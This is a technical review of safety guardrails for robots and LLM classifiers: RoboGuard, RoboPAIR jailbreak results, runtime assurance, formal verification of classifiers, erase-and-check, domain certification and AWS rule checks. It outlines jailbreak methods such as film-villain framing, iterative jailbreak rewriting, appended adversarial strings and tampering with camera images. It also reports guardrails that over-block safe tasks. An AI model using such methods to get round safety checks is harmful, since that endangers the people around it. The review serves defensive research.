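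Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful task, including blocking an exit, driving into a person and secretly watching someone. They worded each task in ten ways and ran each wording in three simulated settings, for 210 runs per attack. Some runs used a plain request, others wrapped the request in a story about a film villain, and the rest used RoboPAIR, a program in which one language model rewrites a jailbreak until it works. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

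| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, film-villain story | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Simulation, RoboPAIR prepared against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Simulation, RoboPAIR given RoboGuard's decisions | not applicable | 2.5% |
| Simulation, RoboPAIR also given its map and constraints | not applicable | 5.2% |
| Physical robot, plain request | 0% | 0% |
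| Physical robot, RoboPAIR | 100% | 0% |

The robot also completed every safe task, with or without RoboGuard.

These results are very good, and they are more convincing because they include attacks designed around RoboGuard. But RoboPAIR had only five rounds to improve each prompt. An attacker who made ten independent tries with the best-informed attack would succeed at least once about 41% of the time.

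The failures came from the trusted model, which sometimes omitted a constraint, such as one treating a hammer as a potential weapon. In one simulated building, RoboPAIR succeeded 4.3% of the time against the full system and 12.8% when the trusted model had to write its constraints without reasoning first. Also increasing the randomness of the model's output raised the rate to 25.7%. The logic checker did not change, so these differences come entirely from the trusted model.

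For the physical trials, the researchers gave a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, 35 harmful requests and 10 safe ones. No failures in 35 independent trials would still be consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. The uncertainty here is larger because the harmful requests were five wordings of each of the seven tasks, so they weren't fully independent.

The safe tasks were also easy for this guardrail, because none required the robot to approach a person. They included finding a place to sit, counting chairs and checking whether a door was closed. In the published examples, the trusted model banned driving to any region containing a person, which would presumably stop a robot from bringing someone a drink. For a simulated disaster, the researchers replaced the rules on harm and privacy with one against obstructing first responders. The robot could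 then triage casualties, and RoboPAIR's success rate fell from 97.5% to 2.5%. So the guardrail can suit a different job, but only if someone chooses rules for that job.

### Later tests of RoboGuard and its rivals

RoboGuard did much worse when other researchers tested it on household tasks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached six guardrails, one at a time, to the same simulated robot in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. They used 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones, which covered dangers such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. They applied five kinds of jailbreak to the unsafe instructions. The table shows averages over the five jailbreaks, with GPT-4o as the planner.

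| Guardrail | When it checks | Attacks with no intervention | Attacks ending in harm | Time on safe tasks (no guardrail = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | not applicable | 47.7% | 1 |
| AgentSpec | Before each action | 80.5% | 35.6% | 1.03 |
| RoboGuard | After planning | 82.0% | 23.9% | 2.77 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | Before planning | 40.0% | 20.1% | about 1 |
| EMBGuard, text only | Before planning | 33.1% | 19.7% | 0.96 |
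| MADRA | Before planning | 22.1% | 13.4% | 2.67 |
| RoboSafe | Before each action | 7.2% | 5.8% | 4.45 |

RoboSafe intervened in the most attacks, about 93%, but it also blocked 91% of the safe instructions, so it hardly distinguished between safe and unsafe tasks. The robot completed 11% of its safe tasks with RoboSafe and 65% with no guardrail. Llama Guard, although Meta designed it for conversations, did far better, intervening in 60% of the attacks and blocking only 2.7% of the safe instructions. Adding the robot's camera image raised the share of attacks in which Llama Guard did not intervene to 54.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary household scene in the image diluted the warning signs in the text.

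The 82% figure for RoboGuard probably overstates its failures. If RoboGuard had done nothing in 82% of the attacks, it could have prevented harm in at most 18% of them, yet harm fell by 24 percentage points. The count probably includes attacks in which RoboGuard rejected the first plan and the planner then produced a safer one. Still, RoboGuard only halved the harm, a much smaller reduction than in its developers' original trials. Those trials used a robot that drives around and inspects things, while a household robot can also start a fire by switching something on.

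The unguarded robot caused harm in fewer than half of the attacks, partly because it was unreliable. It also failed more than a third of its safe tasks. The two planners tested, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, are now old models. A better planner would probably carry out more of the harmful plans that get past a guardrail.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) compared RoboGuard with the team's own system, SafeGate. In SafeGate, a language model first lists the hazards of a command, considering the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. SafeGate then applies fixed rules. It rejects the command if there is a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, and asks a person if critical information is missing or it has no template for the hazard. Otherwise it authorises the command, with conditions that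 a monitor checks before and after every action.

On a benchmark of 230 commands, SafeGate accepted 92.8% of the safe ones and none of the 100 unsafe ones. RoboGuard accepted 74.7% of the safe commands and 39% of the unsafe ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboGuard because this part of the test covered only the decision to accept or reject a command, and RoboGuard is designed to check plans against a map. SafeGate's developers also created the benchmark and the hazard templates.

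SafeGate did less well on ambiguous commands, such as bringing someone a bottle whose contents are unknown. It asked for clarification on only 28% of these, while GPT-4o with a simple prompt asked on 91%. But GPT-4o also failed to approve nearly half of the safe commands outright, which would make it tiresome to use. In a further 30 simulated scenes, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks and RoboGuard allowed 28. These scenes included no safe tasks, so they didn't measure false alarms.

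### Shielding and runtime assurance

Checking a plan in advance doesn't protect someone who steps in front of the robot later. In the household tests, RoboGuard's own processing took 7.6 seconds per task, long enough for a person to walk about ten metres. RoboGuard checks new plans as the map changes, but *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that it lacks continuous control of execution, including ways to recover or roll back.

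Control engineers have long dealt with this by adding a faster check between the controller and the motors. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) explains that even good controllers need this kind of outside layer, because sensors are imperfect and small errors can build up. One method, runtime shielding, blocks particular actions. If the rule is "don't touch the stove", the shield removes every movement that would touch it, and the controller chooses from the rest.

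Runtime assurance adds a backup controller. In the Simplex architecture, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes, a high-performance controller normally runs the machine and a monitor watches for states that are about to become unsafe. The monitor then hands control to a simpler backup that engineers have verified. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses the switch as a rule:

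command sent = the main controller's command, if the predicted next state is in the safe set;
command sent = the backup's command, otherwise.

The safe set must leave the backup enough room to work. Suppose a robot drives at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/(2a) = 1 metre to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot moves 0.2 metres between checks. The monitor therefore lets it continue only if it will still be at least 1 metre from a stationary person at the next check. The robot starts braking when the gap is between 1 and 1.2 metres, and stops in time.

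That guarantee depends on accurate measurements and an accurate model of how the robot moves. If either is wrong, the robot can hit the person even though the switching rule works as designed. For example, if the sensor overestimates the gap by 0.3 metres, braking starts with only 0.7 to 0.9 metres left, and the robot hits the person. The same happens if a wet floor halves the braking force, because the robot then needs 2 metres to stop.

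Verifying the backup can also be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. Systems of this general kind keep the latest trajectory they have confirmed as safe and can return to it at any time. The paper's method kept groups of simulated F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

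Other designs adjust the command instead of switching controllers. Filters based on control barrier functions change a command just enough to keep the machine within safe limits. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), these filters need extra computation and can make the machine switch rapidly back and forth. The paper adds that blending the two controllers' commands makes the result hard to verify, and that calculating every state the machine could reach also takes a lot of computation. It favours Simplex for machines with little computing power and little time to react.

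These methods mostly prevent physical dangers that engineers can express in numbers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing filters for cars focus on collisions and local manoeuvres, and don't check whether the car can still complete its journey within its remaining budget. A collision filter on RoboGuard's Jackal would have the opposite weakness to RoboGuard. It could stop the robot from hitting a person on the way to the fire exit, but not from parking there. Huang and colleagues make the same criticism of current defences generally, because guarantees about a symbolic plan don't extend to continuous motion, and motion controllers operate separately from the language model's reasoning. A robot that takes spoken instructions near people probably needs checks on both its plans and its motion.

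### Robots without a written plan

RoboGuard checks the plan that a robot's planner writes, but vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, so there may be no list of commands to check. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes monitors that look for signs of trouble in the robot's movement instead. Affordance Field Intervention returns the robot to a safe state when it detects that the robot has physically stalled. RC-NF learns from successful demonstrations how the robot and the relevant objects normally move. It can raise an alarm within 100 milliseconds when the movement looks unusual, and the robot then reverses its path or plans again.

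The survey warns that the time a monitor spends diagnosing a problem may cause the collision it was meant to prevent. Unusual movement is also an imperfect sign of danger, because some unusual movements are harmless and some dangerous ones look normal. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. A monitor trained on successful handovers might not flag the motion. Returning the robot to an earlier position also can't undo a spill or an injury.

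Sinha and colleagues divide guardrails for robots in use into those that hand control to a person and those that act alone. The first kind needs a good estimate of the robot's uncertainty. A robot that asks for help too often overwhelms its operators and loses much of its value, and every request adds delay. The robot also needs something safe to do while it waits, which is easy if it hasn't picked up a pan yet and harder if it is holding one over a child.

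Guardrails that act alone can try to steer the robot away before it reaches a hazard. Some use a learned model of the world to predict where the current movement will lead, and others use a language model's general knowledge to judge possible actions. A small early correction may avoid an emergency stop. However, Sinha and colleagues note that learned world models predict unfamiliar situations poorly. A general-purpose robot would also need a guardrail that can recognize almost every kind of danger.

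### Staged hazards and missed objects

Researchers can't put real people in danger to test these systems. *HazardArena* (2026), which tests vision-language-action models rather than guardrails, used a soft mannequin as the baby, an unlit cigarette and a power strip disconnected from the mains in its physical trials. A supervisor with an emergency stop watched every trial. The robot arm had 100 trials for each combination of model, training and instruction, but the objects moved by at most 5 centimetres and 15 degrees between trials. The results therefore measure how consistently the robot handles one scene, and are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in another kitchen or around a moving baby.

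Measuring rare failures also requires far more trials. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 tasks takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Simulation can run that many trials, but only for hazards that somebody thought to include.

A guardrail's own records don't show which hazards it failed to detect. *LabGuard* (2026) converts written laboratory rules into monitors for simulated robots, and reports that they intervened at a rate of 0.5% or less without reducing task success. This is good evidence that the monitors don't interfere with the robots' tasks. But the safety layer itself produced the main violation counts, and the researchers used an independent check only in one controlled pouring experiment, so the low intervention rate is weak evidence about how many hazards the monitors missed.

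Perception errors are a particular problem for RoboGuard because its logic can apply only to what is on the map. In one physical trial, the Jackal received an order to find a person and drive into them. Its map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let it explore, and added a constraint once the mapping software had detected someone. If the software had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no constraint to enforce. For example, if the software detected 95% of people and the trusted model then wrote the right constraint 97% of the time, the robot would have the correct constraint for about 92% of people (0.95 × 0.97), even if the logic checker never made a mistake.

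Sensors also limit what any software can detect. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot with no sense of smell can't tell that milk has spoiled before serving it. An attacker could exploit this dependence on sensors by editing a warning sign out of the camera image.

In RoboGuard's simulated trials, the guardrail received a text version of the simulated map, so the trials didn't measure what happens when the map is wrong. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures. A team could fairly easily estimate how serious these failures would be by deleting or mislabelling some of the people and objects on the guardrail's copy of the map and rerunning the same 210 simulated attacks.

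## Mathematical proofs about guardrail classifiers

RoboGuard's logic checker always enforces its formula, but a wrong map or a missing constraint can still leave people unprotected. Proofs about other guardrails have the same weakness. Each proof shows that a guardrail meets a specification, an exact statement such as "the classifier flags every input in this set". The set can be infinite, so a proof can cover inputs that no one has tested. But someone has to define the set, and for text, defining it is often harder than writing the proof.

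### Why text is hard to verify

Researchers developed many of these methods for images. *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach, which lets every number in an input vary by up to a small amount, ε, and tries to prove that the classifier's label never changes. This works for images because every combination of pixel values is an image, and tiny changes to the pixels rarely alter what the image shows.

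Text has no equivalent of a tiny change, because the number of words changed doesn't determine how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" are the same question in different words.

Researchers can instead work with the vector (a list of numbers) that a language model computes for each sentence, and draw a small region around it. But most points in such a region correspond to no sentence, so a proof can cover infinitely many vectors but very few sentences. The region may also contain sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues had a language model rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", and one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the speaker is human. If the new sentence's vector falls inside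 the region, a proof that the classifier gives the whole region the original's label also guarantees that it mislabels the new sentence.

Proofs also get harder as networks get deeper. A common method calculates the possible range of every number in one layer from the ranges in the layer before, usually ignoring how the numbers depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both output the same number x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −2 to 2. Later layers start from ranges that are already too wide and widen them further. If each layer doubled the width, ten layers would multiply it by about 1,000. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and according to Casadio and colleagues, the fastest version of this method can't prove anything useful about networks deeper than about ten.

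Exact solvers avoid loose ranges by splitting the problem into cases. A common type of neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so a solver can handle the two cases separately. Twenty such neurons can produce more than a million combinations of cases. Solvers can rule out many of them early, but *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) says the method doesn't scale to modern language models. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) also notes that guarantees about neural networks often depend on simplified assumptions or heavy computation.

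### Checking a box at its worst corner

Kezins and colleagues avoid both problems by verifying only the classifier's last layer. The earlier layers turn a prompt into a vector x. The last layer then uses weights w and a constant b to compute a score between 0 and 1, as Anthropic's linear probe does:

z = w · x + b, score = σ(z).

Anyone with the probe's weights could therefore apply this method to it.

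The researchers ran 10,000 harmful prompts through each classifier and collected the vectors. They then drew a box around them, using the lowest value l_i and the highest value u_i in each coordinate i. The specification is that every vector in the box scores above the threshold τ. A box contains infinitely many vectors, but only one corner needs checking:

z_min = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b.

A higher z always gives a higher score, so the lowest score in the box occurs where z is lowest. Each coordinate adds its own term, w_i x_i, to z and can vary within the box independently of the others, so z is lowest when every term is as low as possible. A term is lowest at the lower bound l_i if its weight is positive and at the upper bound u_i if its weight is negative. These bounds define a corner with the lowest score in the box, so if that corner scores above the threshold, every other point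 in the box does too.

Take a vector with two numbers, weights w = (2, −1), b = −1, and a box from (1, 0) to (2, 0.5). The first weight is positive, so the worst first coordinate is 1. The second weight is negative, so the worst second coordinate is 0.5. This gives

z_min = 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5,

and a score of about 0.62. The box is certified at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

The calculation never ends in "unknown", because a failing corner is a point in the box that the classifier would miss. But there may be no prompt that produces that point. Suppose the example had only two samples, (1, 0) and (2, 0.5). They score 0.73 and 0.92, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.7 would catch both. The box would still fail because of its corner at (1, 0.5), which matches neither sample. In a vector with hundreds of coordinates, the worst corner combines hundreds of extreme values that may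 never occur together.

Kezins and colleagues reduced this empty space by rotating the vectors so the box fitted them more tightly. They rotated the weights too, which leaves every score unchanged. They also tried grouping similar vectors and drawing a smaller box around each group.

Even so, the boxes defined harm poorly. The researchers built boxes from 9,900 of the harmful samples and checked which of 100 new harmful and 100 harmless samples fell inside. The single box for Llama-3.1-8B contained only 23% of the new harmful samples, so certifying it would have left most new toxic prompts uncovered. GPT-2's box contained 83% of them, but also between 44 and 65 of the 100 harmless samples, depending on how one reads the paper's definition of precision. A classifier that passed the test on that box would have to flag all of those harmless samples.

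### The Gaussian-mixture version

In a box, a remote corner counts as much as a point in the middle of the data. The researchers' alternative models the harmful vectors as a mixture of K Gaussians, or bell-shaped clouds. Cloud c has a share π_c of the samples, a centre μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ_c, which describes how widely the samples spread in each direction. This method gives the probability that the classifier flags a harmful vector drawn at random from the mixture.

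The last layer's weighted sum turns each cloud into an ordinary bell curve of z values, with mean w · μ_c + b and variance wᵀΣ_c w. The threshold τ corresponds to z = ln(τ/(1 − τ)). Adding up the part of each curve above that point gives

P = Σ_c π_c × [1 − Φ((ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − (w · μ_c + b)) / √(wᵀΣ_c w))],

where Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a.

Suppose the example has one cloud, centred in the middle of the box at (1.5, 0.25), with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1 and no correlation between the coordinates. Then z has a mean of 1.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.61. The certified probability is 99.8% at a threshold of 0.5 and about 73% at 0.8, where the box fails.

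This guarantee is much weaker because the formula is exact for the mixture, but the mixture only estimates where harmful prompts lie. An attacker also doesn't draw prompts at random, and can keep searching for prompts that score below the threshold.

### Results for three classifiers

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them only on toxicity. Every box configuration failed for all three. The table shows the Gaussian-mixture results and how each classifier did on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test samples, which I calculated from the published accuracy figures.

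| Classifier | AUC | Threshold | Harmful samples caught | Harmless samples flagged | Certified probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, best-balanced threshold | 0.96 | 0.48 | 86% | 6% | 55% |
| BERT, lower threshold | 0.96 | 0.13 | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| GPT-2, best-balanced threshold | 0.82 | 0.37 | 85% | 25% | 90% |
| GPT-2, lower threshold | 0.82 | 0.15 | 100% | 83% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both thresholds | 0.99 | 0.80 | 100% | 3% | 80% |

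The best-balanced threshold maximises recall minus the false-positive rate. The lower threshold is the highest one that catches all 100 harmful test samples. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same.

A box can't pass if it contains a harmful sample that the classifier misses, so the single boxes were certain to fail even before their corners were checked. Each one encloses all 10,000 harmful samples, and each classifier missed some of them. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below even the lower thresholds. The smaller boxes may exclude some of the missed samples, because the grouping method can leave outliers out of every group. But the paper gives only one verdict for each set of boxes, so it doesn't show whether one box failed or all of them did.

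The misses are less surprising given that the researchers trained the classifiers on one dataset, AEGIS 2.0, and took the harmful samples from another, ToxiGen. Text filters often do worse on unfamiliar datasets.

The certified probabilities are also a poor way to rank the classifiers. GPT-2 had the lowest AUC, meaning it was the worst at ranking harmful samples above harmless ones, but it had the highest certified probability at the best-balanced threshold. This was partly because it flagged a quarter of the harmless samples, while Llama flagged 3%. The certificate depends only on harmful samples, so a classifier that flagged everything would pass every box and get a certified probability of 100%. A fairer comparison would set all three thresholds to give the same false-positive rate.

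BERT jumped from 55% to 100% because a small change in the threshold moves many samples across it. BERT's mixture had only one cloud, so the method amounts to fitting a single bell curve to its z values. For both percentages to be right, the centre of that curve must correspond to a score of about 0.5, close to the threshold of 0.48.

BERT's results are harder to explain, because it caught 86% of the harmful test samples but had a certified probability of only 55%. Either the test samples were unusually easy or the bell curve fits the scores badly. Counting how many of the 10,000 samples scored above the threshold would settle this, but Kezins and colleagues report only the lowest scores and two examples.

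Even a certified box would leave most of the classifier unverified, because the proof doesn't cover the earlier layers that turn text into a vector. An attacker who rewords a harmful prompt may move its vector out of the box. The boxes also cover only harms like those in the samples, so a toxicity box gives no assurance about weapons or self-harm. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They disproved the claim that these three classifiers flag everything in the boxes, but they didn't produce a verified classifier.

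### Can red-teaming replace verification?

Kezins and colleagues argue that red-teaming shows only that the attacks people tried have failed, and a stronger attack may still exist. They're right about this, and the later success of outside experts and Anvil against Anthropic's classifiers supports them.

The paper's results are weaker support for verification as a way to find flaws. The most convincing evidence against the classifiers was that they missed known harmful prompts, which an ordinary test would also have found. The proof added no new prompts, because nobody can turn the failing corner back into text, and a developer can fix a classifier much more easily with a successful attack than with a list of coordinates. The paper also concludes that current defences in general lack deterministic guarantees, which is probably true, but the study tested none of the guardrails that companies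 use.

Statistical certificates fall between testing and proof. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a method for choosing the instructions of a language model that judges prompts. The method uses a labelled sample to guarantee a limit on the share of attacks the model misses. For example, if a guardrail misses 3 of 300 randomly chosen attacks, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 2.6% of attacks of that kind.

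Such a certificate needs no access to the guardrail's weights and covers the whole guardrail, from text to verdict. But it holds only while the traffic resembles the sample. According to the paper, a new mix of attacks or users can invalidate it, and it doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

### Regions around single sentences

Casadio and colleagues drew thousands of small regions instead of one large box, then measured what share of the regions they could verify and how many new sentences the regions contained. One of their classifiers had to recognise when users were asking whether they were talking to a robot, and another had to recognise medical questions.

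Larger cubes contained more new sentences but were verified less often. With tiny cubes around each sentence (ε = 0.005), the researchers verified up to 99.6% of the regions, but those cubes may have contained no new sentences. Cubes ten times as wide contained up to 48% of the new sentences, but at most 5% of the cubes could be verified. A single large box around a whole class failed, as it did for Kezins and colleagues.

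Regions based on meaning worked better. The researchers altered each sentence by adding typos, changing words or rephrasing it, and drew a box around the vectors of all the versions. An exact solver verified up to 66.83% of these boxes, compared with 50.09% for a solver based on ranges. Boxes built from word changes contained 47.67% of the new sentences.

These figures are more informative than a single pass or fail, but they come from an easier problem. The verified network had two small layers and took in only 30 numbers, which an unverified language model had computed from the text. Programs generated the new sentences using the same kinds of changes that defined the regions. Requests reworded by real users, and especially by attackers, would probably fall outside the regions more often.

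### Limits on how an attacker can edit a prompt

Another type of specification describes what an attacker may do to the text. In 2024, Dong and colleagues called for guarantees against every attack that changes the prompt by no more than a set amount. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) had already proposed such a guarantee for attacks that add text to a harmful prompt.

Its method, erase-and-check, defends against attackers who append a string of odd characters to get past a filter. The guardrail runs its filter on the full prompt, then again with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to d tokens. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the attacker's string has at most d tokens, one of these versions is the original harmful prompt. So if the filter catches 90% of harmful prompts without added text, erase-and-check catches at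 least 90% of them with any appended string of up to d tokens.

This proof covers every step from text to verdict, and it lets the attacker choose any string. But erase-and-check needs more computation than running the filter once, and it raises more false alarms. With d = 20, the filter runs 21 times. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, erase-and-check could wrongly flag up to 21%, though the true rate would probably be much lower because the 21 versions of each text are so similar.

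The guarantee is also limited by the filter's recall on the original prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B caught around a third of the new harmful prompts in Young's test, so the certificate would guarantee catching only about a third of prompts like those.

Attackers can also avoid the specification by rewriting the whole request as a story or a business question. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out that erase-and-check and SmoothLLM, a related defence, give no guarantee against attacks that don't have the form they assume. SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that changing a limited number of characters will break the attack. This is plausible for a string of odd characters but not for a persuasive story, which still makes sense with a few typos. Researchers are still developing defences of this kind, for example in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026). An operator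 should check which attacks a guarantee covers before relying on it.

### Domain certification

A specification can also apply to the answer and let the attacker send any prompt. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) does this for chatbots that should stay on one subject, such as health.

Their method, VALID, uses two language models. The main model, L, writes an answer y to the prompt x. A much smaller guide model, G, trained only on the permitted subject, calculates how likely that answer is without reading the prompt. VALID accepts the answer only if

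log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ k × N,

where N is the answer's length in tokens and k sets how strict the test is. If the answer fails, the main model tries again, up to T times, and then the system declines to answer. For any prompt, the probability that the system gives a particular answer y is then at most

2^(kN) × T × G(y).

In each attempt, the main model produces y with probability L(y|x), and VALID accepts y only if that probability is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). So the chance that one attempt produces y and passes it is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and the chance over T attempts is at most T times that. This bound holds for any prompt the attacker chooses, because G(y) doesn't depend on the prompt.

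Suppose k is 5, T is 1 and an answer has 20 tokens. If the guide model gives an off-topic answer an average probability of 2⁻⁸ per token, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹⁶⁰ = 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. If it gives an on-topic answer an average of 2⁻² per token, the limit is above 1, so the certificate doesn't restrict that answer.

Emde and colleagues tested this on medical questions, with Llama-3-8B as the main model. Without the guardrail, the model scored 73.4% on the PubMedQA benchmark. With a limit of 10⁻⁵ on the probability of each off-topic answer in a test set, the score fell to 66.7%. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, it fell to 47.7%, because VALID rejected many correct answers.

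These limits apply to each answer separately, so they are much weaker than they sound. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a system that handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic answer from the test set per year. That is about 315 million requests a year, so any single answer would appear at most about once every three years. But if the test set contained 1,000 answers, together they could appear up to 315 times a year without breaking the limit. There are also far more possible off-topic answers than any test set could contain, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't calculate the total probability.

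The guide model also causes mistakes because it isn't given the prompt. A tax chatbot's guide model assigns "Once a year" the same probability whether the question is how often to file a tax return or how often to shower, though it is a good answer only to the first. VALID also can't reliably distinguish good medical advice from bad, since both are on topic. It is best suited to keeping a narrow chatbot from being used for unrelated tasks.

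### Checking answers and actions against written rules

Some specifications are much easier to write because an organisation already has exact rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a guardrail for such cases and describes it in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* The customer uploads a document, such as a returns policy, and the system extracts logical rules and a list of variables for the customer to review. When a chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the exchange into those variables, and a logic program checks the result against the rules.

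Suppose a shop's rule is

(days since purchase ≤ 30) and (unworn) → refund allowed.

A customer writes, "I bought these shoes 20 days ago and only wore them to one wedding", and the chatbot promises a refund. If the translation sets "unworn" to false, the check can't confirm the promise. But if it sets "unworn" to true, the program proves that the promise follows from the rules, even though the promise is wrong. The logic is sound in both cases, but the result depends on whether the translation is accurate.

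The check leaves out any fact that has no variable in the policy. AWS gives the example of a student who says they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The check may label this "valid" if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. AWS also says the checks don't protect against prompt injection, can't run while an answer is streaming, and return findings without blocking anything, so the customer's application has to handle the findings.

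AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises both "provable assurance" and "up to 99% accuracy". Both can be true only if the proof covers one part of the process and the accuracy figure covers the whole. *VERAFI* (2025) says that the product implements a published method by Bayless and colleagues. According to *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), that method exceeded 99% soundness in its developers' own benchmarks, meaning that it very rarely accepted an invalid statement as valid. This is a good result, but it comes from testing, as it would for any other guardrail. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), AWS added a tool in June 2026 that rewrites variable descriptions to reduce ambiguous translations.

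An agent's tool calls need less translation, because they already consist of a command and its arguments. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that checks every call against rules in Lean, a language for programs and proofs. For an exchange in a shop, the rules require that the order belongs to the customer and that the customer has confirmed that exact exchange. LeanGuard takes these facts from its own records and the shop's database, so neither the agent nor an attacker's email can supply a false confirmation. If a fact is missing, LeanGuard denies the call.

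The researchers proved that the program allows a call only when the rules permit it, with the rules interpreted as statements in temporal logic like RoboGuard's. They then tested it with five Qwen models on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without LeanGuard and none with it, as the proof guarantees. Task success was 72.7% without LeanGuard and 70.9% when it explained each denial to the agent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

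The rules covered only the part of the benchmark's policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. A language model judging the agents against the full policy found violations in 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard and 6.5% with it. The judge makes mistakes, so some of the remaining violations may not be real. Still, the gap between zero and 6.5% illustrates that a proof covers only the formal rules, which may be narrower than the policy people care about.

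Strict rules can also stop useful work. In a separate test of prompt injection, Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read data but not to change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The attacks that still succeeded didn't break the rules, so preventing them would take better rules or another kind of guardrail.

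### Verified guardrails in production

AWS's automated reasoning checks are the clearest example of formal methods in a commercial guardrail. They became generally available in August 2025, and AWS announced their extension to Sydney in June 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*, 2026). The language model that translates the text is unverified, and the product checks answers against a customer's rules instead of classifying harmful content. LeanGuard is still a research system. No developer appears to have announced a formally verified guardrail classifier in production.

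A different kind of proof could help ensure that a guardrail runs at all. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses protected hardware to produce evidence that an agent's developer ran a particular guardrail. If Anthropic had required such evidence for every route to its models, it might have noticed much sooner that its biology classifiers were off for contractors. But the evidence doesn't show that the guardrail's decisions were right. The method also requires the guardrail's code to be public, so a dishonest developer can practise jailbreaking it in private and still present a genuine proof that it ran.

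## Standards, surveys and policies: how practitioners choose a tier

Published standards can help a company choose guardrails, but most of them grade something other than guardrails, such as the company's whole security programme or a single application. A company with a high grade may therefore still have a badly protected chatbot.

### Maturity models for the whole organisation

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (May 2026) divides a company's AI security work into twelve categories, such as identity management, data security and incident response. Each category has five levels. At Level 1, the company has no AI-specific security measures, so there is nothing to assess. Each higher level has one to three "control objectives" per category, and meeting one suggests that the company has reached that level.

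Guardrails come under application security, along with human approval and restrictions on tools. The Alliance's examples are ordinary products, including Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and OpenAI's moderation service, and it names no frontier technique in its description of the model. It stresses that the model doesn't assess whether a particular AI project is secure. A bank, for example, could reach Level 4 in application security and still run a customer chatbot with a badly chosen guardrail threshold.

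MITRE, a US non-profit, published a broader model in November 2023 that assesses how ready an organisation is to adopt AI. According to WitnessAI's *Understanding the MITRE AI maturity model* (2026), the model has 20 dimensions with one multiple-choice question each, and an organisation reaches a level only after meeting the benchmarks of the level below. WitnessAI correctly notes that a readiness score doesn't block harmful prompts, though the company has an interest in saying so because it sells software that does.

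The main objection to these ladders is that they encourage companies to adopt more sophisticated controls than they need. A board told that its company is at Level 3 will naturally ask how to reach Level 4, even if the company's only AI system summarises meeting notes. The Cloud Security Alliance anticipates this and advises most companies not to aim for Level 5 in most categories, because the small reduction in risk often isn't worth the extra cost. It suggests Level 3 or 4 in most areas for many large companies, and Level 2 or 3 as a starting point for small ones.

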